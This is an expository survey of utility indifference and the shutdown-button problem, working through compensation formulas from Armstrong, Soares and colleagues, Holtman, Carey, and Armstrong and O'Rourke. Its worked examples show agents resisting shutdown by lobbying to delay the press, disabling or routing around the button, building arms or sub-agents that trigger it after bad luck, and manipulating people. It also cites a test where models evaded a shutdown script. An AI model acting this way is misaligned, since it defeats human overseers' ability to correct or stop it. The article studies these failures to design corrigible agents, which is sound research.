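# Later corrections to the compensation in utility indifference and their consistency over time

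## The shutdown button and the compensation for pressing it

Utility indifference is a way of designing an artificial agent's goals so that the agent expects the same total score whether or not a particular event occurs. This event is usually a human pressing a shutdown button. An agent with almost any goal will do worse at that goal once it is switched off, so by default it has a reason to keep people from pressing the button. Utility indifference tries to remove this reason by adding compensation to the agent's score when the button is pressed, equal to the amount the agent loses from the press. Individual papers also call this compensation a correction term, a corrective reward or a compensatory reward.

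The idea comes from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, where Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, pictured an AI with uncertain motives and a person in a room with a finger on a detonator. An AI that cared about the explosion would start by seizing the detonator, but an indifferent one would not bother. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), Armstrong among them, worked the idea out in detail for a shutdown button in *Corrigibility* and found serious faults in it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, grouped this work and its successors under one name and explained that such methods are attractive because the designer can make a simple change to the agent's reward even when the reward itself is too complicated for people to understand.

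Researchers still disagree about how hard real systems would be to switch off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews a test in which three leading models evaded a shutdown script in 88% to 95% of runs, and argues that such results fall well short of showing that a catastrophically dangerous system would resist shutdown.

### Two goals and five requirements

The agents in this literature maximise expected utility. They assign a number, called a utility, to every outcome and choose the act with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain is 60% likely. Being dry but stuck with an umbrella is worth 5, being wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whether or not it rains.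 Leaving it at home yields an average of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. Adding the same constant to all these utilities would not change the choice. Compensation relies on this fact, because a bonus that the agent gets whatever it does after the press cannot affect its later choices.

Soares and colleagues start from two utility functions. The normal goal, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and they do not fully trust it. The shutdown goal, U_S, rewards shutting down safely. They simply assume that someone has written a good U_S, and admit that this is unrealistic: an agent halfway through constructing a building might endangers people nearby if it stopped all its machinery at once. The task is then to combine the two into a single function U that meets five requirements:

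1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause a press in some other way.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only in so far as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it maximises U_N.

The second and third requirements concern incentives rather than prohibitions. Soares and colleagues considered penalties for deception and for blocking the button, but rejected them because they wanted an agent with no reason to look for loopholes. An agent that gains from misleading its programmers, but is penalized for "deception", has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

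Later work still uses the list as a benchmark. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) presents a different method as satisfying the first three requirements and the last, with an extension for the fourth. Thorstad, however, drops the third requirement from his own statement of the problem, arguing that an agent whose actions are about to cause a catastrophe might do well to invite a shutdown.

### Why a fixed payoff fails

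The model has three steps. The agent first takes an action, a1. The programmers then decide whether to press the button, and the agent makes an observation, o, which reveals whether they pressed it and perhaps other things. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2. It chooses a2 to maximise U given a1 and o, and it chooses a1 knowing that it will choose a2 in this way. Problems arise because the first action can affect the probability of a press.

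The obvious way to combine the goals is to score the agent by U_N if the button is not pressed and by U_S if it is, where U_S gives a fixed value c for shutting down and less for anything else. Suppose, for illustration, that carrying on undisturbed is worth 10 and that a press has a 50% chance. If the agent leaves the programmers alone, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c. If talking them out of it reduces the value of carrying on by 1 and the chance of a press to 10%, the expected score becomes 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, which is higher whenever c is below 7.75. If the agent could instead provoke a press, raising the chance to 90% with the same loss of value, it would do so whenever c was above 10.25. Between these two figures the agent gains from neither manipulation, but the range shrinks as the loss from manipulating gets smaller. With a loss of 0.1, it runs only from 9.775 to 10.025.

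Soares and colleagues prove both halves of this in general. For a given manipulation that loses the agent utility, there is always a payoff low enough to make the agent prevent the press, and for the opposite manipulation there is always one high enough to make it cause the press. In a case this simple, they can also fix the problem by setting c to the most that U_N could yield without a press, which is 10 here.

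That fix requires the designer to know the right figure before switching the agent on, and the figure to stay right afterwards. Neither is likely. The agent's expected utility under U_N changes while it runs. If the agent wins a lottery and now expects 50, a payoff of 10 is far too small, and the agent has reason to stop anyone from pressing the button. If its plans collapse and it expects only 2, it has reason to get the button pressed.

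### Letting the agent compute the figure

Armstrong's proposal in 2010 was to have the agent's own expectations supply the balancing amount. He considered an event X with two outcomes, 0 and 1, where outcome 1 might set off the explosives. In worlds where X comes out 0, the agent keeps its original utility u. In worlds where X comes out 1, it gets

v = u − U(E1) + U(E0),

where E1 and E0 are the sets of worlds that share the same history up to X and then divide according to its outcome, and U(E1) and U(E0) are the average utilities the agent expects in each. The formula takes away what the agent would expect on the explosive side and puts in its place what it would expect on the other. The two averages of v are then equal, and the agent gains nothing from a change in the odds. Armstrong recommended a quantum measurement for X, partly because nobody can easily shift its probability and partly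 because the correction breaks down, with a division of zero by zero, if one outcome becomes impossible.

The 2015 version carries the same subtraction over to the three-step model. U equals U_N if there is no press, and U_S + f(a1) if there is one. The compensation is

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

Here E[U_N | no press; a1] is the agent's expected U_N if it takes action a1 and no press follows, and the other term is defined similarly. The first term adds the utility the agent would have expected without the press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The second term subtracts the utility the agent expects from the shutdown goal, which removes its reason to cause a press. Since f depends only on a1, this is an action-time compensation, meaning that the agent's expectations when it acts determine the amount, before anyone knows whether the press will come.

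The apparent circularity in the definition of f is harmless. The value of f depends on what the agent will do after a press, and the agent's behaviour depends on U, which contains f. But once the agent has taken a1, f(a1) is a constant, and adding a constant does not change which a2 is best. After a press, the agent therefore chooses the a2 that maximises U_S. This is Theorem 3 of the paper, and it satisfies the first requirement.

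What the agent does before the press takes a few lines more. Its expected score for an action a1 is

E[U; a1] = P(no press; a1) × E[U_N | no press; a1] + P(press; a1) × (E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1)).

Put the definition of f into the last bracket, and the two U_S terms cancel. What remains in the bracket is E[U_N | no press; a1], the same quantity that stands in the first half of the sum. The two probabilities add up to 1, so

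E[U; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1].

Of two first actions, the agent therefore prefers the one with the higher value of U_N given no press (Theorem 4). It will not give up any of that value to make a press more or less likely. In the example with invented numbers, leaving the programmers alone is now worth 10 and either manipulation is worth 9, regardless of how likely a press is.

Theorem 5 restates the result in terms of behaviour. Before the observation, the agent acts exactly like one that pursues U_N and believes that no press will occur. If no press occurs, it continues to act like an ordinary U_N agent. A reader of Armstrong's LessWrong post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, which presented the idea, had noticed the same thing about the original scheme, and Armstrong agreed. This behaviour seems to satisfy one reading of the fifth requirement, but it is also the source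 of the act-as-if-certain critique, the objection that an indifferent agent behaves as if it were certain the button will never be pressed.

### Managing the news

The probability of a press no longer appears in the agent's calculation. But the agent still averages U_N over the worlds in which no press occurs, and it can influence which worlds those are.

Soares and colleagues show this with a coin. Under U_N, heads is worth 10 utils (units of utility) and tails is worth nothing. The agent can sit and watch the toss, or it can build a small mechanical arm that presses its own shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Suppose that the coin is fair and that, if the agent only watches, the result has no bearing on whether anyone presses the button. Then

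E[U; watch] = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

With the arm in place, no press occurs only if the coin lands heads. Given no press, heads is certain, so

E[U; arm] = 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10.

The agent builds the arm. The coin still lands tails half the time, and the arm improves no outcome as measured by U_N, but it changes the compensation. If shutting down is worth 0 under U_S, the agent with the arm receives 10 utils on every press, the full value of a win, even though every press follows a loss. Theorem 4 doesn't prevent this, because it rules out only manipulations that lower the value of U_N given no press, and the arm raises that value.

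The name for this behaviour, managing the news, comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it against evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them. The incentive grows with the stakes. An agent could accept an absurd gamble and arrange for the button to be pressed unless it wins the jackpot. It would also have reason to dismantle an arm that pressed the button after heads. Doing so would violate the second requirement, just as building the first arm violates the third. An agent that cannot reach its own button could commit itself to doing damage after bad luck, so that the programmers press it.

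A similar plan came up in the discussion under Armstrong's post. A commenter imagined a lottery ticket that loses 1 with 99% probability and wins 99 with 1% probability, so its expected value is zero. An agent indifferent to its own death buys the ticket and arranges to die if it loses. It survives only in worlds where it has won, so under indifference it seems to value the worlds where it dies at 99 as well. Armstrong replied that his definition compares only worlds with the same history up to X. Dying with a losing ticket is therefore compared with surviving with a losing ticket, and dying does not erase the loss. The commenter accepted this.

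The reply seems right for a quantum measurement, because nobody can make its outcome depend on the lottery. It does not carry over to the 2015 formula. People press a shutdown button for reasons, and an arm can press it for a reason the agent chooses, but f(a1) averages over everything that might follow a1, including how the coin lands. Press-time compensation, which is computed from the situation after the press, could at least take the coin's result into account.

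The other complaint about the formula is that it fails the fourth requirement. Because U_S cancels out of the agent's calculation, the agent will not give up even a trivial amount of U_N to ensure that the machines or successors it builds obey a shutdown command, however badly U_S rates their disobedience (Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper). In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) adapted a variant from his earlier idea. Soares and colleagues say that this variant avoids the failure, but that its agent still acts as if it held false beliefs and takes bad gambles.

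### Plans that survive until tomorrow

Having the agent recompute its compensation as events unfold causes other problems, according to *Utility indifference*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital that credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein. If the agent's utility function does not account for the later recalculations, the agent will disapprove of the compensation its future self will use. If the function does account for them, the compensation makes up for any harm the agent does to the shutdown goal, so the agent ignores that goal altogether.

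The first half of this dilemma describes a failure of dynamic consistency. An agent is dynamically consistent if it later carries out the plan it earlier judged best, and would not pay to bind its later self. In the classic economic treatment, *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked whether a person will stick to a spending plan when free to reconsider it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes someone who wants to save for retirement but, at each chance to save, prefers one more small indulgence. Suppose she plans in January to save money in June, but spends it when June comes. If she foresees this, she may pay a fee in January for an account that locks the money away. An agent can change its plan because of new information and still be dynamically consistent, but the saver learns nothing unexpected between January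 and June. She changes her plan because she weighs the same pleasures differently once one of them is close.

The 2015 agent passes this test in its three-step world. It evaluates both of its actions with one function U, in which a1 has already fixed the compensation, so its later preferences agree with its earlier ones. It builds the arm, and when the coin lands tails it still accepts the arm pressing the button. Dynamic consistency therefore does not make an agent safe. A correction that stops the agent from managing the news could also make it inconsistent, but a setting with one press after one action is too small to show much of this. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that an agent with many actions and observations needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history, but they do not develop the point.

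### Holtman's car factory

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) uses a longer example, which Holtman also ran as a computer simulation. An agent manages a car factory for 25 time steps and can build petrol or electric cars in each. People at first prefer petrol cars, which are cheaper, but they gradually discover the drawbacks and decide that production of these cars should stop. They then press a button that replaces one of the agent's goals with another, rather than turning the agent off. Holtman suggests thinking of the button press as a new law against selling petrol cars.

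The goals here are rewards for each step, written R, whereas Soares and colleagues used utilities for a whole history. Under the normal goal R_N, a new petrol car earns 2 and a new electric car earns 1. Under the shutdown goal R_S, a new petrol car earns −2 and a new electric car still earns 1. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards over the life of the factory, with each step counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. Strotz showed that discounting at a constant rate, as here, does not by itself make anyone abandon a plan, so if an agent in the factory abandons one, something else must be the cause.

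The people press the button at the end of step 6 unless the agent influences them. The agent can lobby, which means spending some of its production capacity to make them press it earlier or later. It has five possible actions in each step. The rewards below are calculated from the prices per car, before any discounting or compensation.

| Action in one step | Reward before the press | Reward after the press |
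|---|---|---|
| Build 10 petrol cars | 20 | −20 |
| Build 9 petrol cars and lobby for an earlier press | 18 | −18 |
| Build 9 petrol cars and lobby for a later press | 18 | −18 |
| Build 10 electric cars | 10 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Each time the agent lobbies before the button is pressed, it therefore gives up one petrol car, or 2 units of reward. One act of lobbying advances or delays the press by a number of steps that Holtman calls the lobbying power. He sets it to 0.6 unless he says otherwise, so five rounds of lobbying for delay would delay the press by three steps. Holtman gives the agent a perfect model of its small world, including the people's deliberations, and the agent works out the consequences of every course of action before it builds the first car.

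## When the compensation is computed

The agent with the mechanical arm gains because of two features of the 2015 formula. The formula fixes the payment for a press before the coin has landed, and it bases the payment only on worlds in which no press occurs. A designer can change either feature, which gives three versions of the compensation to compare:

- Conditional compensation, as in 2015: f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].
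- Unconditional compensation: f(a1) = E[U_N; a1] − E[U_S; a1].
- Press-time compensation: f(w) = E[U_N; w] − E[U_S; w], where w is the state of the world just after someone has pressed the button.

In the unconditional and press-time versions, the U_N term represents what the agent would achieve if it kept pursuing its normal goal despite any press. None of the three amounts depends on what the agent does after the press, so the agent still chooses its last action by U_S alone, and all three versions satisfy the first requirement. They differ in what the agent does beforehand.

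### The coin and the arm again

In the coin example, heads is worth 10 under U_N, tails is worth 0, and the arm presses the button after tails. Suppose shutting down is worth a constant s under U_S.

Conditional compensation is 10 − s here, so the agent receives 10 after either heads or tails. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, as in the earlier calculation.

Without the condition, the compensation uses the agent's overall expectation of U_N. The arm does not affect the coin, so this expectation is 5 and the compensation is 5 − s. After tails, the agent receives 5. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, which is still more than the 5 it gets for watching.

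With press-time compensation, the agent works out the amount only after the arm has moved. By then the coin shows tails and carrying on would be worth 0, so the compensation is 0 − s and the agent collects 0. Building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching, and this is the only version that removes the gain.

The difference can matter a lot when a payoff is large but unlikely. Suppose a ticket has a 1% chance of winning 1,000, so it is worth 10 on average. The agent can build an arm that presses the button unless the ticket wins.

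| Compensation | Total after tails | Coin with the arm | Ticket with the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Unconditional | 5 | 7.5 | 19.9 |
| Press-time | 0 | 5 | 10 |

If the agent were offered a certain 15 instead of the ticket, it would refuse under conditional or unconditional compensation and accept under press-time compensation. In general, let p be the probability of a press once the arm is in place, and let D be the average U_N in worlds without a press minus the average in worlds with one. The arm adds pD to the agent's score under conditional compensation and p(1 − p)D under unconditional compensation. Dropping the condition therefore multiplies the reward for managing the news by 1 − p, which reduces it most for the gambles most likely to lead to a press but never removes it.

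These figures for the unconditional version also rely on s being constant. Suppose shutting down is worth 4 after tails and 0 after heads. The agent subtracts the average, 2, although the arm ensures that every press comes after tails. It collects 4 + 5 − 2 = 7 after tails, and the arm is worth 8.5. Press-time compensation avoids this too, because it subtracts the 4 that the agent is about to receive.

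The algebra explains why. In every state that follows a press, the agent's expected U_S cancels and its expected U_N from that state takes its place. The expected score for an action a1 is therefore

P(no press; a1) × E[U_N | no press; a1] + P(press; a1) × E[U_N | press; a1] = E[U_N; a1].

The 2015 formula had E[U_N | no press; a1] in both halves of the sum. Here, by contrast, the bad outcomes that trigger a press keep their own low values. The agent neither gains nor loses by attaching a press to them, so it has no reason to avoid an arm that doesn't otherwise reduce its utility.

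### The older formulas in the car factory

Holtman ran conditional and unconditional compensation in his simulated car factory, partly to check that it reproduced failures others had predicted. The factory has 25 steps instead of three, so he had to decide what a1 should mean. He took it to be the last action before the press, not the whole series of actions before it. After the press, the program goes back one step, to the previous state and action, and computes the agent's expectations from there.

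Conditional compensation fails in the factory for a reason that the coin example does not show. The simulated agent predicts its world perfectly, so one step before the button press it knows the press is coming. Its expected value "if no press follows" is then an average over worlds whose total probability is zero, which means dividing zero by zero, a problem Armstrong had warned about in 2010. The simulator still has to use some number, and Holtman somewhat arbitrarily chose zero. As a result, the agent received almost no compensation for the petrol cars it could no longer profitably build, and it lobbied for delay at all five lobbying powers he reports, from 0.2 to 5. At a power of 5, the people never pressed the button during the life of the factory.

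Holtman points out that no other constant would have worked better. The compensation has to match what the agent loses, and a number chosen in advance, like the earlier fixed payoff, does not. An agent that is almost but not completely certain of a press would avoid the division by zero, but its compensation would then depend on its beliefs about worlds it considers extremely unlikely. Those are probably among its least reliable beliefs.

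The agent did much better with unconditional compensation. It ignored the button at lobbying powers of 0.2 and 0.5, but at a power of 1 it lobbied twice to bring the press forward from the end of step 6 to the end of step 4. It had the button pressed after two steps at a power of 2, and after one step at a power of 5.

The motive comes from computing the compensation from one step before the press. Suppose the agent's last action before the press is to build 9 petrol cars and lobby for an earlier press. It has already received 18 for those cars. To work out the compensation, the program replays this action under both goals, which gives 18 under R_N and −18 under R_S. It adds the difference, 18 − (−18) = 36, to the agent's score, or 4 for each car. This bonus doesn't compensate for any loss, because the agent built the cars and received the reward for them before the press.

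The agent will get a bonus of this kind whenever the press comes, but it discounts later rewards and so prefers to get it early. With a discount of 0.9 per step, receiving 36 one step sooner is worth about 3.6, while a round of lobbying reduces reward by 2. At a lobbying power of 1, one round moves the press by a full step, so lobbying is worthwhile. At 0.5, the agent needs two rounds, which together lose more reward than the earlier bonus adds. If the last action had been worth more under the shutdown goal than under the normal goal, the same mistake would have produced a penalty and a reason to delay the press.

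Compensation computed at the time of the press covers only what comes after it, so cars that the agent has already built are not counted. Holtman gives a proof for this version, and in his simulations of it the agent did not lobby at any of the same five lobbying powers.

### A gamble at step 3

Holtman also added the coin and the arm to the factory. At step 3 the agent may take a gamble that either doubles its output to 20 petrol cars or reduces it to none. If it gambles, it also builds a small arm that presses the button if it loses. The arm uses no production capacity. Holtman switched lobbying off and tried chances of winning from 30% to 70%, in steps of ten percentage points. He compared an agent without compensation, one with conditional compensation and one with press-time compensation.

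| Agent | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compensation | declines | declines | declines | declines | gambles |
| Conditional | gambles | gambles | gambles | gambles | gambles |
| Press-time | declines | declines | indifferent | gambles | gambles |

The agent without compensation is cautious because losing the gamble reduces its reward twice. It builds no cars at step 3, and the early press leaves it earning 10 instead of 20 in each of the next three steps. The second loss is about 24.4 after discounting. If P is the probability of winning, the gamble breaks even with ordinary production when 40P − 24.4(1 − P) = 20, which gives a P of about 0.69. This fits the change in behaviour Holtman found between 60% and 70%.

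With conditional compensation, the agent treats a win as certain, because the button goes unpressed only if it wins. It gambles even when its chance of winning is 30%, although gambling then produces 6 cars on average and it could build 10 without risk. With press-time compensation, the agent considers only the output. Gambling produces 20P cars on average, where P is the chance of winning, so the agent gambles only when P is above one half.

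So the press-time agent no longer takes bad bets for the sake of the arm, but it does take good bets that have the arm attached. Holtman counts this as a failure of the third requirement, since the agent has helped to cause a press. He suggests a world where the agent can take the same gamble without the arm and where building an arm uses resources. An agent indifferent to the button would then skip the arm to save those resources.

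### An agent that goes to sleep

In the coin example, press-time compensation works because the state after the press includes the result of the toss. It matters a good deal who is assumed to know that result. This question came up in 2016 in the comments on Armstrong's post *Double indifference is better indifference*, which is mainly about agents that tamper with their own probability estimates.

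A reader first considered a scheme in which the designer fixes the weight of each button setting. An agent receives between 1 and 10 units of material, with equal probability. It makes paperclips if nobody presses the button and staples if somebody does, and each case has a weight of one half. The agent's best plan is to press the button only when it receives 10 units. It then averages 5 units when the button isn't pressed and 10 when it is, for a score of 7.5, although it still receives only 5.5 units on average.

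Armstrong replied that compensation does not work like this. If someone presses the button when the agent has n units, the agent gains the paperclips it would have expected to make from n units and gives up the staples it expects to make from them. For every n, its score is the same with or without a press, so the agent cannot gain by pressing the button only for certain values of n.

The reader then changed the example so that the agent would not know n. The agent builds a sub-agent and sleeps for the rest of the game, so it cannot see what happens. The sub-agent receives between 1 and 10 units of material that can only be made into paperclips. It can press a button that switches the sleeping agent's goal from paperclips to staples, and it can make 42 staples without using any of the material. If the sub-agent makes paperclips and never presses the button, the sleeping agent expects a score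 of 5.5.

Suppose that the agent instead builds a sub-agent that presses the button after receiving 5 units or fewer. Half the time it receives 6 to 10 units, does not press, and makes 8 paperclips on average. The other half of the time it presses and makes 42 staples. The sleeping agent then has to work out what it would have scored if its goal had not changed. If it looks at the cases in which its goal does not change, it finds an average of 8 paperclips. Its compensation is therefore 8 − 42, its total after a press is 42 + 8 − 42 = 8, and its expected score is

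0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 8.

The sub-agent does the job of the mechanical arm, pressing the button after bad draws so that the agent can count them as good ones. The amount of material does not change. An agent that took n into account when the button was pressed would gain nothing from this. But a sleeping agent cannot observe n, and computing the compensation later does not help if the agent has learned nothing in the meantime.

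### A press that may fail

Armstrong answered that he had been sloppy with his definitions. In his intended version, pressing the button starts a process that changes the agent's goal, and this process has a very small chance of failing. The agent's compensation is the value it expects from its old goal if someone presses the button and the change fails, minus the value it expects from its new goal if the change succeeds:

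E[U_N | press, change fails] − E[U_S | press, change succeeds].

In the sleeping agent's case, a press happens only after a draw of 1 to 5 units. If the change fails, the sub-agent makes paperclips from that material, 3 on average. The total after a successful press is now 42 + 3 − 42 = 3, and the expected score is

0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5,

exactly what the agent would get without any presses. Another participant put the idea in terms of tossing a coin, after each press, that comes up heads once in a billion times. Only tails changes the agent's goal, but the agent chooses its plan as if the coin will come up heads.

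The repair works because it changes what the agent can infer. An agent that learns no press has occurred can infer something about whatever would have caused one. With the arm in place, it can infer that the coin landed heads. It can't infer anything about the coin from learning that a press has failed, because the failure is random and nothing earlier in the world influences it.

The reader who had raised the problem then rewrote Armstrong's formula to make this explicit. Let "failure" mean that the change would fail if anyone pressed the button. For an agent that sleeps throughout and so never updates its beliefs, the expected score is very nearly

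P(no press) × E[U_N | no press, failure] + P(press) × E[U_N | press, failure] = E[U_N | failure].

Nothing causes the failure, so observing it and bringing it about from outside lead to the same expectations. Researchers write the second expectation with a "do" operator, as E[U_N | do(failure)]. This is a causal counterfactual, which describes what would happen if someone set one variable and left everything that came before it unchanged.

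The coin example illustrates the difference between conditioning and intervening. With the arm in place, E[U_N | no press] is 10, because only heads leaves the button unpressed. E[U_N | do(no press)] is 5, because the intervention is like someone holding the button up. The arm pushes against it without effect after tails, and the coin still lands tails half the time. Soares and colleagues had suggested in 2015 that counterfactual reasoning of some kind might prevent managing the news, but they left the details to future work. Researchers still disagreed in 2025 about whether this repair is enough to solve the shutdown problem.

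Allowing a press to fail also fixes the undefined term in Holtman's simulation. Even an agent that is certain the button will be pressed can assign a small probability to the press failing, so the average it needs is no longer over worlds it considers impossible. The quantum measurement in Armstrong's 2010 proposal had much the same purpose.

The repair has problems of its own. A follow-up post, *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, describes a hidden die that very occasionally triggers one of two mechanisms, one that holds the button up however hard anyone pushes and one that forces it down without anyone pushing. The agent gets credit for U_N only in worlds where the button is held up, and for U_S only in worlds where it is forced down. Nobody's push has any effect in those worlds, so the agent has no reason to press the button or to guard it. Giving almost all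 the weight to worlds where the button is held up yields a form of utility indifference.

An agent that plans for these rare worlds has the strange belief that, in the ordinary world, people's intention to press the button is unrelated to whether it goes down. It will accept bets that make sense only on that assumption. In the post's other, more worrying example, people push the button, see it stay up, and turn to bombs instead. The agent cares about just such worlds, and the bombs would lower its score under U_N, so it has a reason to make sure in advance that people won't resist after a failed press, for instance by manipulating them psychologically. People could promise not to use bombs in that case, but the post dismisses this as brittle and unrealistic.

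Press-time compensation seems open to the same worry. Its first term is the value of continuing to pursue U_N after people have pressed the button. Real people would probably fight back if the agent did this, which would lower the compensation and give the agent a reason to weaken them beforehand. This problem could not appear in Holtman's basic factory, because the people there cannot resist further once they have pressed the button.

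### Going around the button

The arm and the sub-agent both exploit the link between a press and bad news. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, raised an objection that does not depend on bad news. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an AI system does not know at first what a person wants and learns it from what the person does. Carey asked whether a shutdown button would still protect people if the programmers had made a mistake in the system's reward function.

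In Carey's games, a safe plan gives the person a reward of 1, and a risky plan gives either 2 or −50 with equal probability. In nine games out of ten, the AI system has the right reward function. In the tenth, a sign error gives it a reward function with 54 in place of −50, so it prefers the risky plan whatever the person recommends. One route to the risky plan passes through a "button state", in which the programmers have hard-coded the system to shut down if the person tells it to. Another route avoids this state.

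Carey first considers what he calls a very naive form of utility indifference. If the system shuts down in the button state, it receives whatever it would have expected, on arriving there, from carrying on. Suppose that a faulty system expects 54 and that going around the button reduces its payoff by 0.01, as in the more favourable of Carey's two examples. The system gets 54 if it passes through the button state, whether or not the person shuts it down, and 53.99 if it goes around, so it passes through and the person can stop it. The person can then benefit, for instance by recommending the safe plan and ordering a shutdown if the system heads for the risky one anyway. This yields a payoff of 1 in nine games out of ten and 0 in the tenth, for an average of 0.9.

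Now suppose that going around the button adds 0.01 to the reward instead of subtracting it. Carey considers this just as realistic, since the system might find another use for the button's hardware or computing power. A faulty system now compares 54.01 with 54 and avoids the button state, so a change of 0.02 in the reward has made the shutdown button useless. The person loses 50 whenever the sign error coincides with the bad version of the risky plan, which happens in 5% of games and lowers the average by 2.5. Since the person can't win more than 2 in any game, the average is negative whatever they do.

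The compensation still makes a difference. Without it, a faulty system that was sure the person would order it to shut down would give up almost all of the 54 to get around the button, whereas with it the system would give up nothing. But the compensated system also has no reason to keep the button, so any small benefit from avoiding or dismantling it is enough to make the system do so. Carey adds that one can read the detour as the system removing the parts of itself that carry out a shutdown, so the example is also relevant to the fourth requirement.

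The objection concerns compensation that the system computes on reaching the button state, which includes press-time compensation. Such compensation makes pressing and not pressing equally good from that point on, but it does not make the route to that point as good as the alternatives. Computing the amount earlier does not help. Under the 2015 formula, the agent ranks its first actions by the U_N it expects without a press, so it still prefers a detour that adds 0.01 to U_N. The same is true when a press may fail. All of these designs remove the agent's reason to give up utility to avoid a press, but they give it no reason to refuse a gain in utility from avoiding one.

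Carey discusses setting the compensation to what the system would have received by avoiding shutdown altogether. In the example, this would raise the compensation from 54 to 54.01. The system would then be exactly indifferent between the two routes, so its goals would not determine which one it took. The designers could tell it to follow the person's wishes whenever it is indifferent. But a system compensated this way is indifferent in every button state, and whenever its actions can change the probability of a shutdown. It would have to defer to the person in all those situations, which defeats the purpose of giving it any autonomy. Carey leaves the problem unsolved.

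Holtman's factory behaves in the same way. In one set of simulations, the press-time agent could press the button or disable it at step 3, and either action could change the number of cars it built in that step. When these actions reduced output by 1%, the agent did neither. When they left output the same, it was indifferent between pressing, disabling and doing neither. When they raised output by 1%, it always pressed or disabled the button, and was indifferent between the two.

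Holtman's answer is to make sure that tampering leaves the agent worse off, which he thinks is usually not very difficult. In one of his designs, a remote centre keeps sending the agent signed messages that let it continue using its normal goal, and the agent treats their absence as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key, which would take resources it could use to build cars. He would also add a penalty to R_N for any object that enters a safety zone around the agent's hardware. This gives the agent a positive reason to leave the button alone, but Holtman accepts that it might find loopholes in the definition of the zone.

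## Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward and their alternatives to it

The press-time compensation in the coin example handles only a change from an agent's normal goal to its shutdown goal. Armstrong and O'Rourke generalize it to any two goals and call it a corrective reward. They also describe two methods without compensation, which tie the agent's reward to events it cannot influence. They try all three methods on the same misbehaving robot, which works at a concert venue.

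### The wristband robot

The venue sells alcohol, and half of its visitors are too young to drink it. At the door, the robot can see whether a person looks old enough, and appearances are right two times out of three. It then gives the person a wristband marked "18 and over", refuses one, or asks for ID, which shows whether the person is old enough. If it decides without asking, there is a 1% chance that a human will check the person's ID afterwards and correct any mistake. Later the same robot decides whom to serve at the bar.

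The robot has two rewards. The door reward, R_a, is −1 if the robot asks for ID and −1 if a human has to correct it. The bar reward, R_d, is 1 for serving someone with a wristband and −1 for serving someone without. Either reward works well alone. A robot given only R_a judges people by appearance. It is wrong a third of the time and humans catch 1% of its mistakes, so it loses an average of 1/300 per person, whereas it would lose 1 each time it asked for ID. A robot given only R_d serves exactly the people who have wristbands.

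The trouble starts when the designers add the two rewards together. If the robot judges by appearance, half of the people end up with wristbands, and its expected total per person is

−1/300 + 1/2 = 149/300, or about 0.50.

If it gives everyone a wristband, a human catches a mistake in 1/2 × 1/100 = 1/200 of cases. The robot then loses 1 at the door and earns nothing at the bar. In all other cases it loses nothing at the door and earns 1 at the bar, so its expected total is

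−1/200 + 199/200 = 99/100.

The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband. Minors who get a drink then make up 49.5% of all attendees, compared with 16.5% when the robot judges by appearance.

A larger fine for mistakes would not fix this. With the model's figures, the robot keeps giving wristbands to young-looking people until the fine exceeds 249, and then it starts asking them for ID. It never simply refuses them, because refusing is better than giving only when the fine is above 297, and asking is better than refusing once the fine passes 201.

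### Compensation for a change of goal

The designers want a robot that pursues only R_a at the door and only R_d at the bar. If they just schedule a change of goal between the two jobs, a robot that knows it will later be scored on R_d will prepare at the door by handing out wristbands.

In Armstrong and O'Rourke's definition, the agent should pursue a reward R up to time t and a reward R′ afterwards. Its score for the whole episode is R′ plus a single payment, which it receives at time t + 1:

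C = V*(R, h) − V(R′, π_A, h).

Here h is the history up to t + 1, everything the agent has observed and done so far. The first term, V*(R, h), is the highest expected total of R that any policy (a rule that picks an action for every history) could still achieve from h. The second term is the total of R′ that the agent expects if it keeps following its own policy, π_A. The payment therefore gives the agent what it could have achieved under its old goal and subtracts what it expects to get under the new one.

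The first term describes a course of action that the agent will not take, so the definition has to specify which one, and it uses the best. The second term has to cancel the reward the agent will actually receive. Suppose the best possible policy would earn 10 under R′ from some history, but this agent plans poorly and will earn only 8. If the payment subtracted 10, the agent would end up 2 short and would have a reason to avoid histories where it expected to perform badly. Subtracting 8 avoids this shortfall. For a perfect planner, the best possible reward and the reward it will actually receive are the same.

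The proof that this works (Theorem 17 of the paper) treats the times before and after the change separately. After the change, C and the earlier payments are constants, so the agent maximises R′.

Before the change, the agent looks ahead from some earlier history h_m to all the histories h that it might reach by time t + 1. Its expected score is

V(R′, π_A, h_m) + E[V*(R, h)] − E[V(R′, π_A, h)],

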